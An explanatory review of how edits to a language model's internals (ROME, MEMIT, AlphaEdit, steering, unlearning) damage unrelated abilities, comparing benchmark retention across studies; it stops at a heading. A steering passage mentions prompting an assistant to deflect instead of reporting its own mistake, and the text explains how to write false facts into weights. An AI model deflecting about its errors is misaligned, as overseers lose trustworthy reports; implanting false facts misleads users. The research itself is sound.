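# Which capabilities break first when a language model's internal representations are edited

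## What does it mean to edit a model's internals, and how is the damage measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. People who want a trained model to behave differently usually train it further or change the prompt. Researchers have also developed ways to edit its internals, by finding where a fact, concept or tendency seems to be represented and altering it there. They do this to correct outdated facts, remove private or dangerous material, reduce bias, or learn how the model works.

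Such edits often change more than their target. For example, a model edited to add a new fact may get worse at arithmetic. Collateral damage is the loss of an ability that the researcher meant to leave alone. Edits damage some abilities more than others, and studies disagree about which ability goes first. Some of that disagreement probably reflects real differences between edits and between models, and some comes from the tests and from how researchers compare scores.

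### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design in a way that suits anyone who wants to intervene in it. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vector through a stack of layers, and converts the result into probabilities for the next token. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small network of two weight matrices) works on the current token alone. Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so that at layer *l*

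h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the running vector, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. This running vector is the residual stream. The word "activations" covers all the vectors that the model computes at each layer while it processes text, the residual stream among them. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, whereas activations exist only while the model runs.

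Editing the residual stream can cause collateral damage for two reasons. First, whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a change at layer 10 can affect every later layer. Second, the stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that write to it. It has between a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that layer 25 of a 50-layer model has a hundred times more neurons before it than the stream has dimensions. Many signals must therefore share the same space, so a change along one direction will probably disturb something besides its target, though we can't tell from this alone which ability will suffer.

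Much factual recall seems to run through the MLP blocks. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) notes that these blocks hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and argues that they work like a lookup table, in which a key responds to a pattern in the text and an associated value shifts the prediction. In an idealised example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026), attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first MLP matrix then recognises the pair as one person, and the second adds facts about him that are stored in the weights and not in the prompt, such as that he plays basketball.

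The experimental evidence comes largely from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as one asking where the Space Needle is, and recorded every activation. Then they added noise to the subject's name, which made the model fail to give the answer, and put the clean activations back piece by piece to see which ones restored it. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring what a middle-layer MLP had added at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention at that position recovered only 1.6.

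This picture does not hold for every family of models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models and found the same pattern in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention blocks contributed more than the MLPs. The four models they present in most detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and one of their checks contradicted the tracing until they switched to a blunter way of silencing a block. Still, an edit that targets the MLPs because of the GPT-2 results may change components that play a different role in Qwen.

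### Four kinds of edit

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, or rotates them towards it, while the model runs. To make a shop's chatbot sound warmer, for example, an engineer can record the activations for the word "Love", subtract those for "Hate", and add the difference at one layer while the chatbot writes. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the original model is back as soon as the steering stops. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, therefore count steering as easy to reverse. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the same vector can have different effects, depending on the activations it is added to and how the remaining layers process the result.

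Concept erasure changes activations or weights so that a given concept can no longer be read from them. For example, a firm that sorts job applications by machine might want to erase gender from the vectors that represent each applicant. The best-known method, *LEACE* (2023), makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear classifier may still recover it. Other erasure methods change the weights instead of the activations.

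Model editing is a small, targeted change to the weights that replaces one stored fact with another and lasts until someone reverses it. For example, when a company appoints a new chief executive, an edit can make the model give the new name. Meng and colleagues demonstrated this with a false fact, altering one MLP matrix of GPT-2 XL so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

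Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. For example, a private person may want her details removed, or a newspaper may want its articles removed. The researcher supplies a forget set, the texts to remove, and usually a retain set, texts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Most methods change the weights, but *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), also includes some that only alter the prompt or filter the output. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), retrains some of the weights to move activations on the forget set towards a random direction. Ren and colleagues also distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress it. They cite evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it, since clever prompts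 or a little further training bring the material back.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats editing and unlearning as the same optimisation problem with different desired answers. Editing might turn "Paris is the capital of France" into "Paris is the capital of Germany", while unlearning leaves a blank after "Paris is the capital of". The paper defines collateral damage using preservation probes, which are questions whose answers should not change. For an edit about the capital of France, one such probe is "Who is the president of the United States?" An edit passes if, on every preservation probe, the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after the edit stays below a fixed tolerance.

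No one can list everything a model ought to keep, so researchers use control tasks, which test abilities that the edit should not change. These are mostly existing benchmarks. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) describes testing general ability with MMLU alone as the standard choice.

### The usual tests and what a guesser scores on them

Tests of factual recall can be closed-book or open-book. In a closed-book test the model answers from its weights alone, which *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares to a student in an exam hall. In an open-book test the prompt contains the source text. This usually helps a great deal, and every model in *NanoKnow* (2026) improved sharply when the prompt included a passage with the answer. If closed-book scores fall after an edit but open-book scores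 hold, the model can still read and answer, and the edit has damaged the stored facts or the model's access to them.

TriviaQA is the common closed-book test. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, built it from 95,000 question-and-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. They also attached documents to the questions, but closed-book testers leave these out. The model writes a short answer, and a program compares it with the accepted answers, ignoring capitalization, articles and punctuation. This matching can reject correct answers. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that a program had marked wrong on a similar test, Natural Questions, and found 20 that were correct but worded differently and 20 that were correct but missing from the answer key. An edit that changes only how a model phrases its answers could therefore be mistaken for one that makes it forget facts.

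*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which covers broad knowledge with 14,079 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In the original procedure, the model does not have to write anything. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D and takes the highest as its answer, so even a ruined model scores about 25%. The three smaller GPT-3 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, also scored about 25% when Hendrycks and colleagues tested them intact, so severe damage could have left their MMLU scores unchanged.

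Researchers usually measure commonsense with three tests. In HellaSwag, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), the model reads the start of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog, and picks the most likely of four endings. People get 95.6% right. In *WinoGrande* (2019), the model picks which of two candidates fills the gap in a sentence like "Ann gave Mary an umbrella because _ had left hers at home". People score 94%. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing yields 20% (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, 2023).

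The usual test of arithmetic is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Harder problems are used to test longer reasoning. AIME is an American competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems with free-form answers. *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (2025) puts the chance of guessing a free-form numerical answer correctly at effectively zero. GPQA Diamond, by contrast, is multiple choice, with 198 graduate-level science questions and four options each, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

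| Test | Usual label | Answer format | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | closed-book recall | short free text | about 0% |
| MMLU | broad knowledge | one of four options | 25% |
| HellaSwag | commonsense | one of four endings | 25% |
| WinoGrande | commonsense | one of two candidates | 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | commonsense | one of five options | 20% |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | number | about 0% |
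| AIME | long reasoning | whole number, 0 to 999 | about 0.1% |
| MATH-500 | long reasoning | free mathematical answer | about 0% |
| GPQA Diamond | long reasoning | one of four options | 25% |

These benchmarks test more than the capabilities they are labeled with. MMLU is treated as a knowledge test, but some of its questions require counting the numbers from 25 to 100 or adding up powers of an imaginary number. Nine of the ten subjects on which GPT-3 did worst were mathematical or heavy on calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that GPT-3 completed the rule for the order of operations correctly but then gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. An edit could lower an MMLU average by destroying facts or by destroying the ability to apply them, and the average alone wouldn't show which. GSM8K has a similar problem, since a model can get a wrong answer by planning the steps badly or by multiplying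 wrongly. GPQA Diamond is classed as a reasoning test, but doing well on it also requires a lot of knowledge of chemistry, physics and biology.

### Edit strength and retention

Edit strength is the size of the intervention. For steering, it is the coefficient that multiplies the added direction; for model editing, the number of edits; and for methods that delete parts of the network, the share of weights removed. Kolbeinsson and colleagues, who also studied compression, removed between 25% and 75% of a model's weights in steps and tracked how the scores changed. Testing a range of strengths is much more informative than testing one, because two abilities may decline along curves that cross, and then which one appears to fail first depends on the strengths tested. Strengths also can't be converted between kinds of edit. There is no known number of rewritten facts that equals a steering coefficient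 of 4, so a claim that steering harms arithmetic more than model editing does needs another basis for comparison, such as equal success at the intended change.

The damage itself is usually a comparison of scores, and there are two ways to make it.

Raw retention = score after the edit ÷ score before it

Chance-corrected retention = (score after − chance) ÷ (score before − chance)

Correcting for chance can reverse which ability appears more damaged. Suppose an edit lowers a model's score from 45% to 27% on a four-option test and from 14% to 4% on a free-answer test. Raw retention is 60% on the four-option test and 29% on the free-answer test, which makes the free-answer ability look much more fragile. But random guessing scores 25% on the four-option test, so the model fell from 20 points above chance to 2, a chance-corrected retention of 10%. On the free-answer test chance is zero, so retention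 stays at 29%, and the four-option ability is the more damaged of the two by this measure.

Chance correction is the better default for comparing tests with different formats, but it is unreliable when a model starts close to chance. If a model scores 27% on a four-option test before the edit, it is only two points above chance, so a one-point fluctuation changes retention by 50 percentage points. The correction also relies on a broken model guessing, which is reasonable when the tester compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. But when the model must write out its answer and a program searches the text for it, a badly damaged model may produce nothing usable and score 0%, which makes corrected retention negative.

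The margin above chance also depends on the model's generation. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out, 14 points above chance. Sixteen models from 2025 averaged 79% in *VeRA* (2026), 54 points above chance. A five-point fall would erase more than a third of GPT-4's margin but less than a tenth of the newer models' average margin.

### Sampling error

A score on a finite test is an estimate, so some apparent damage is due to chance. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error (roughly how much the score would typically vary from one set of similar questions to another) is √(p(1 − p)/n). On 100 questions at 65% accuracy, this is √(0.65 × 0.35/100), or about 4.8 points, so two equally accurate models could easily score five points apart.

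Larger tests give less noisy scores. At the same 65% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 points on all of MMLU and 1.3 points on WinoGrande's validation set, which has 1,267 questions (*WinoWhat*, 2025). It rises to 3.4 points on GPQA Diamond and nearly 9 on a year's 30 AIME problems, so the tests for long reasoning tend to be the noisiest. Researchers often let a model attempt each problem several times and average the results, which reduces the noise from randomness in its answers but not the error from having so few problems.

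Retention magnifies sampling error because it divides by a margin that may be small. Suppose the invented model above had faced 100 questions on each test. If we treat the runs before and after the edit as independent, the standard error is about 22 points for the 10% retention on the four-option test and about 16 points for the 29% on the free-answer test, so the data would not show which ability the edit had damaged more. On a four-option test as long as MMLU, the standard error for the 10% retention would shrink to about 2 points.

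Comparing the edited and unedited versions of a model question by question removes much of the chance variation, since both usually answer the same questions. It cannot distinguish a loss of knowledge from a real but shallow change. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) tested unedited models on MMLU with the contents of the answer options shuffled, and every model lost accuracy even though the questions meant the same thing. A drop of a few points after an edit may likewise come from a change in how the model handles lettered options, with its knowledge intact.

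## Which capabilities fall first when facts are edited into the weights?

Edit strength is easiest to measure in model editing, because researchers can count the facts they have rewritten. Most methods do little visible harm in the first ten or twenty edits, and most eventually wreck the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that editing harms all abilities about equally. Their scores show larger differences between abilities, but no consistent order. Arithmetic word problems fell first in one experiment and commonsense questions in another. In a third, the order depends on whether one corrects for guessing.

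### How ROME writes one fact

Meng and colleagues used ROME (rank-one model editing) to make a language model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a lookup table. W maps a key k, the pattern of neuron activity that a subject's name sets off, to a value Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. An edit changes W so that one key returns a new value.

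ROME first finds the key by running the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", and averaging the neuron activity at the last token of the name.

Next, before changing any weights, it searches for the value, a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if it replaced the block's output at that token. The search also penalizes vectors that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still represents the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

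The last step changes the matrix. If k′ and v′ are the key and the new value, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk′)(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ ÷ (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′)

where C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added part is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. Multiplying W′ by k′ gives exactly v′. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v′ − Wk′) × (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′)

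This follows from the first formula and shows how collateral damage can arise. The edit adds some of the same change to the output for any key that overlaps with the Space Needle's key. The C⁻¹ term minimizes the total disturbance to existing keys, but a space of a few thousand dimensions is too small for every subject's key to avoid overlap.

### How MEMIT writes thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts a whole batch at once. Let the columns of K be the keys of the new facts, and let R hold the differences between the values they should return and the values they return now. MEMIT then adds to the matrix

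Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000. A higher weight protects old associations at the expense of new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, a 2024 analysis, identifies the main difference between the two methods. ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts a small error on new facts in return for less error on old ones.

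MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the activations at layer 8 that would make the model state each new fact. Then it edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. Each edit alters what the later layers receive, so MEMIT recomputes the activations before editing the next layer.

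When the researchers wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in this way, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left that accuracy at 0.9%.

MEMIT's advantage shrinks when edits are made one at a time, as they would be to keep a model up to date. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, and accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously, as it did with ROME. With ROME, some individual edits could also disable the model, but MEMIT was more robust to this.

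### Early tests of general ability

These experiments measured damage to other facts. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of abilities. They applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 (7B) and LLaMA-2 (7B), then tested the edited models on eight tasks: arithmetic word problems, logical inference between sentences, closed-book questions, questions about a passage, dialogue, summarization, finding names in text, and judging sentiment.

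The four methods were ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a small weight update. KN finds individual neurons that seem to express a fact and adds vectors to their weights. A single KN edit, which changed less than 1% of the parameters, brought LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task. With ROME, scores fluctuated and drifted downwards as edits accumulated. Larger batches of edits also tended to do more harm, even when the researchers applied only one batch.

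The KN result is weak evidence about which ability is most fragile. Three of the eight tasks offer only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50% on them. A model that scores nearly zero on those as well has probably stopped producing usable answers. Comparing abilities requires scores from models that are damaged but still answering.

### Do all abilities fall together?

Li and colleagues provide such scores. They edited facts one at a time, using a standard set of false statements called CounterFact, and tested the models after various numbers of edits. Three of their tests suit a comparison: MMLU for broad knowledge, CommonsenseQA for commonsense, and GSM8K for arithmetic word problems. Their result tables don't include closed-book recall, so we have to use MMLU as the measure of knowledge.

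The researchers claim that all abilities suffer about equally, which looks reasonable on a graph. With ROME, Llama-2-7B's scores hardly changed in the first 20 edits and were all close to zero after 100. Any order of failure must appear between those points, but the researchers took only one reading there, at 50 edits. In that reading, MMLU had fallen from 45.9% to 27.0%, CommonsenseQA from 59.2% to 20.3%, and GSM8K from 14.4% to 4.2%.

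The edited model kept 29% of its original score on GSM8K, 34% on CommonsenseQA and 59% on MMLU, so GSM8K fell most in relative terms. After correcting for chance, CommonsenseQA fell most. Its score was almost exactly the 20% expected from guessing, so the model kept about 1% of its original margin above chance, compared with about 10% on MMLU and 29% on GSM8K. The table shows the same calculation for other runs. PMET is a method closely related to MEMIT.

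| Model and edits | MMLU, raw | MMLU, corrected | CommonsenseQA, raw | CommonsenseQA, corrected | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 50 with ROME | 59% | 10% | 34% | 1% | 29% |
| Llama-2-7B, 100 with MEMIT | 97% | 92% | 91% | 86% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, 50 with ROME | 62% | 37% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B, 100 with MEMIT | 39% | −1% | 46% | 24% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B, 10 with PMET | 100% | 99% | 55% | 36% | 102% |

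After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B, performance on arithmetic word problems had clearly dropped the most by either measure. After 10 PMET edits to Mistral-7B, commonsense had lost most of its margin, while the other two capabilities were intact. The results after 50 ROME edits to Mistral-7B best fit the claim of equal damage, since the corrected figures lie between 37% and 44%.

Most of these gaps are larger than sampling error. In the first row, the standard errors of corrected retention are roughly 2 points for MMLU, 3 for CommonsenseQA and 4 for GSM8K. But each row comes from a single sequence of edited facts, and a different sequence might damage the abilities in a different order.

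### When a score falls below chance

After 100 ROME edits, Llama-2-7B scored 0.07% on MMLU, or about 10 correct answers out of 14,079. Random guessing would have yielded about 3,500, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. Li and colleagues extracted each choice from the model's written reply, so an empty or garbled reply counted as wrong. They call this failure to answer the muting effect. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested replied to everything with empty strings or random characters.

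This also complicates the corrected figures for 50 edits, which assume that a damaged model guesses. A model that guessed would score about 20.3% on CommonsenseQA, as the edited model did, but so would one that answered a third of the questions as well as before and the rest with gibberish. In the second case, raw retention would be the better measure, and GSM8K would be the most damaged ability after all. Li and colleagues do not report the number of unusable replies, which would distinguish the two cases. By either measure, CommonsenseQA lost more than MMLU in that run.

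Tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers behave differently. Li and colleagues used this method for ToxiGen, in which a model classifies statements as hateful or not. After 100 ROME edits, Llama-2-7B scored zero on CommonsenseQA, but its ToxiGen score rose from 43% to 50%. A reader who saw only the ToxiGen score might conclude that editing had helped. Many of the badly damaged models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67% on ToxiGen. These figures add up to 100%, as one would expect if each model gave every statement the same label.

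The written answers also suggest what goes wrong in arithmetic. One GSM8K question asks for a program's total downloads over three months, with 60 in the first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The intact model correctly answered 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, the model still worked out 180 and 126 for the later months, but it left out the first month and answered 306. After 100 edits, it answered 126, the figure for the third month. Its calculations were correct both times, but it didn't add up all three months. After 50 ROME edits, by contrast, the model multiplied 3 by 3 and answered 9. One question is weak evidence, and the model's overall GSM8K score had not fallen after 50 MEMIT edits, but the example shows that a lower score does not necessarily mean a model has become worse at calculation.

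### Tests that a model could not pass anyway

Li and colleagues also edited GPT2-XL. After 500 MEMIT edits, it scored 21% on MMLU, 20% on CommonsenseQA and 1.6% on GSM8K, about the same as before editing. These tests could not have measured any real loss, because the intact model was already at or below chance on the first two and solved almost none of the arithmetic problems in the third.

A control task on which a model already scores at the floor can show that editing has stopped the model from answering, but not that it has done partial damage. With PMET, the model stopped answering, and every score fell to zero within 50 edits. The only hint of partial damage came from BBH, a collection of difficult tasks with varied answer formats, where GPT2-XL's score fell from 3.8% to 1.9% after 1,000 MEMIT edits. The other three scores stayed the same.

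### Does size protect a model?

Floor effects also weaken the evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models resist editing better, which they based on six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. All six started close to chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA and below 5% on GSM8K, so their scores can mainly show when each model stopped answering.

The damage from editing did not depend on model size in a simple way. After 10 ROME edits, the two smallest models scored zero on every test. The models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters still scored 25% and 23% on MMLU, but those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion scored only 2% and 3%. The MEMIT comparison is even less informative because the results for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

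Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite trend in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL's scores were largely unchanged, but those of LLaMA-2 (7B) and LLaMA-3 (8B) fell to nearly zero. This comparison is weak too, because the three models differ in design and training as well as size, and at least on GSM8K, GPT-2 XL scored close to zero even before editing.

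Luo and colleagues provide better evidence. They used AlphaEdit, a newer method, on 13 models with between 1 billion and 123 billion parameters. Editing facts in one school subject lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects, especially in mid-sized models. Larger models also lost accuracy, but less. Larger size probably reduces the damage from AlphaEdit, but nobody has shown that it does so for every editing method.

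Li and colleagues' other finding about resilience, that models trained to follow instructions decline more slowly, is also doubtful. MEMIT did less harm to the chat version of Llama-2-7B than to the base version, but after 100 edits the instruction-trained Mistral answered no questions, while the base Mistral still answered some. The ROME scores reported for the Llama chat model may well come from the base model, because the two sets are almost identical and the chat model's GSM8K score drops from 20% to the base model's 15% after a single edit.

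### Why many edits break a model

Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of capabilities to how much the weights change. They measured how far ROME altered each entry of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, relative to its original value. After one edit, 10% of the entries had changed by more than 17.1%, and after 15 edits, 52% had changed by that much. They argue that the model overfits, learning the new facts so closely that it loses more general patterns.

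Gu and colleagues' remedy, RECT, trims each update before adding it to the weights. It keeps the 40% of entries with the largest relative change, assuming that these carry the new fact, and sets the rest to zero. This preserved over 94% of the editing performance. Keeping only 20% made the edits less successful. GPT-2 XL did better with RECT than without on summarization and both kinds of question answering, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT would still work after more edits.

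Ma and colleagues give a more mathematical account based on a matrix's condition number, which is the most it stretches any vector divided by the least. If a matrix returns the value v for the key k before an edit, getting v back afterward may require a slightly different key, but the rest of the network still supplies the old one. They prove an upper limit on how different the new key must be. This limit rises with the condition number, so a high condition number allows serious disruption but doesn't guarantee it.

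In LLaMA-2, the condition number rose rapidly as edits accumulated. The largest singular value of the combined MEMIT updates grew from about 7 after 10 edits to 935 after 200, and for ROME it grew from about 7 to 58. Ma and colleagues' remedy, PRUNE, limits this growth. It keeps any singular value of the combined updates that is no greater than the original matrix's maximum, and replaces any larger value with that maximum plus the logarithm of the value's ratio to the maximum. After 100 MEMIT edits, LLaMA-2 with PRUNE performed almost as well as the unedited model, while LLaMA-2 without it scored close to zero. With MEND, however, PRUNE only raised the number of edits the model could tolerate from about 10 to 20.

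Some of Ma and colleagues' scores weakly suggest that recall fails before reasoning. After 20 ROME edits that changed the definitions of concepts, LLaMA-2 scored 6.5% on Natural Questions, a closed-book test, and 75.1% on GSM8K, a reasoning test. With PRUNE, the scores were 23.4% and 89.4%. This comparison deserves little weight because Li and colleagues measured only 14% on GSM8K for the unedited Llama-2-7B, so Ma and colleagues must have sampled or scored the test very differently.

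The two groups also disagree about MEND. Ma and colleagues saw severe losses within 20 edits, whereas Li and colleagues found Llama-2-7B unharmed after 1,000. Li and colleagues did not check whether the edits had worked, so their edits may have barely changed the model. Stable scores on control tasks are evidence for a method only if it also makes the intended change.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a third account. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, so a change of the same size is much larger, relative to normal variation, along the directions where they vary little. With MEMIT and ROME, greater relative distortion was associated with worse recall of the new facts and more damage to unrelated ones, but with AlphaEdit there was no significant link. Ren and colleagues call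 their theory a hypothesis that could still prove false. None of the three accounts yet predicts which ability should fail first.

### Do newer methods avoid the collapse?

Newer methods postpone the collapse, in some cases by thousands of edits. AlphaEdit, the usual point of comparison, samples existing keys and allows only changes to the matrix that leave those keys' values almost the same.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) used each of AlphaEdit, MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT to make all 20,877 edits in CounterFact, testing the models on language-understanding tasks along the way. Scores fell to nearly zero with all four methods, typically within the first 4,000 edits. With the paper's own method, scores did not collapse over the full set of edits, though they fell somewhat on recognizing paraphrases.

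*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) tested Llama3-8B over 10,000 edits on a wider set of abilities: knowledge, arithmetic, programming and language understanding. AlphaEdit was competitive at first but declined more noticeably later, while MEMIT and ROME declined further. The paper's own method, RLSEdit, preserved these abilities better throughout. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that older methods deteriorated rapidly over 1,000 edits. It reports that a common way of grading edits, feeding the model the correct answer token by token, overstates how well they work.

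*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) comes closer to ranking the abilities. It tested four models and found the largest losses on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Scores held up better on HellaSwag, the commonsense test, and XSTest, which the study uses to measure robustness. The study suggests that robustness may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is. However, the stable scores came from models that were weak to begin with and may have had little room to fall. Llama3-8B, which started with the highest XSTest score, held it for about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply to the level of the others.

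### Editing models that reason at length

Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They tested it on GPQA Diamond, ARC-Challenge (school science questions), and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question).

| Edits | GPQA Diamond | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 87.8% | 46.1% |
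| 10 with ROME | 18.7% | 85.2% | 43.3% |
| 10 with RECT | 20.2% | 86.3% | 44.7% |
| 10 with AlphaEdit | 25.8% | 88.0% | 45.5% |
| 100 with AlphaEdit | 24.7% | 88.1% | 45.8% |
| 100 with ROME or RECT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 with MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The GPQA Diamond results are weak evidence that graduate-level reasoning is the most fragile ability here. Ten ROME edits lowered the model's score by about a third, to 18.7%, but that drop is 20 questions out of 198, and the unedited model scored less than 4 points above chance. The edited model scored below chance, so some of its answers were probably missing or unusable.

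The mathematics results give no clearer order. Ten ROME edits lowered the average score on a set of mathematics tests by 2.7 points, compared with an average loss of 5.2 points across the three tests in the table. Ten RECT edits to the same model showed the reverse, with a loss of 8.4 points in mathematics and 3.9 on the other tests. The choice of editing method can therefore change which ability declines more.

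AlphaEdit did best of the methods that change the weights, and mathematics performance changed only slightly even after 100 edits. But the model's accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 15.5% to 8% over a series of edits, a loss that did not show up in the reasoning tests. AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B retained hardly any of the new facts after a long series of edits, whichever settings Ren and colleagues tried.

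Reasoning models can also abandon an edited fact as they reason. Ren and colleagues changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to Dagobert. The edited model's reasoning began with "Dagobert", but it then questioned that answer, falsely stated that Eteocles was a Frankish king, and settled on Clovis I instead. *CRANE* (2026), a study of reasoning models that also process images, likewise found that existing editing methods fail on them in three distinct ways.

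Both papers favour keeping new facts outside the model and looking them up when needed. In Ren and colleagues' tests on the DeepSeek model, a simple retrieval system gave the new answer 90% of the time after a series of edits, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit. Retrieval makes each answer slower but leaves the weights unchanged.

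## Which capabilities fall first when activations are steered?

Steering does damage only while it is applied, but the damage can be as severe as that from a long series of fact edits. Steered models have usually lost more of their above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests than on arithmetic or mathematics tests. This evidence comes from a few models and tests, and part of the drop in knowledge scores may reflect models getting worse at picking lettered options rather than losing knowledge.

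### How steering works

The basic formula is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, and α is the coefficient that sets the strength.

Researchers often obtain v by comparing two sets of texts. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, wanted a vector for honesty. They used 50 scenarios in which the model plays an assistant that has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The model answered each one twice, once under an instruction to report truthfully and once under an instruction to deflect. Averaging the activations over each set of answers gives two mean vectors, and their difference is the steering vector:

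v = mean for honest answers − mean for evasive answers

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topic, mostly cancels out. Herbster and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and used its direction. On Llama-3.3-70B, this direction was almost the same as the difference of means. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.94 for the honesty vector and 0.99 for a compassion vector. They scaled v so that a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the gap between the two averages.

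Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a model's activations. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the vector from the list. Each position in the list, called a feature, has its own direction. The rebuilt vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant. To steer towards philosophy, for example, a researcher finds a feature that is active when the model discusses philosophy and uses its direction as v.

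O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead clamped features, fixing each one's value at a constant c on every token. They also added back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This is equivalent to ordinary steering with α = c − z, where z is the feature's natural value on that token. A clamp of 12 therefore adds 12 units on a token where the feature was inactive, but only 2 where its value was already 10.

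### Strength, layer and token position

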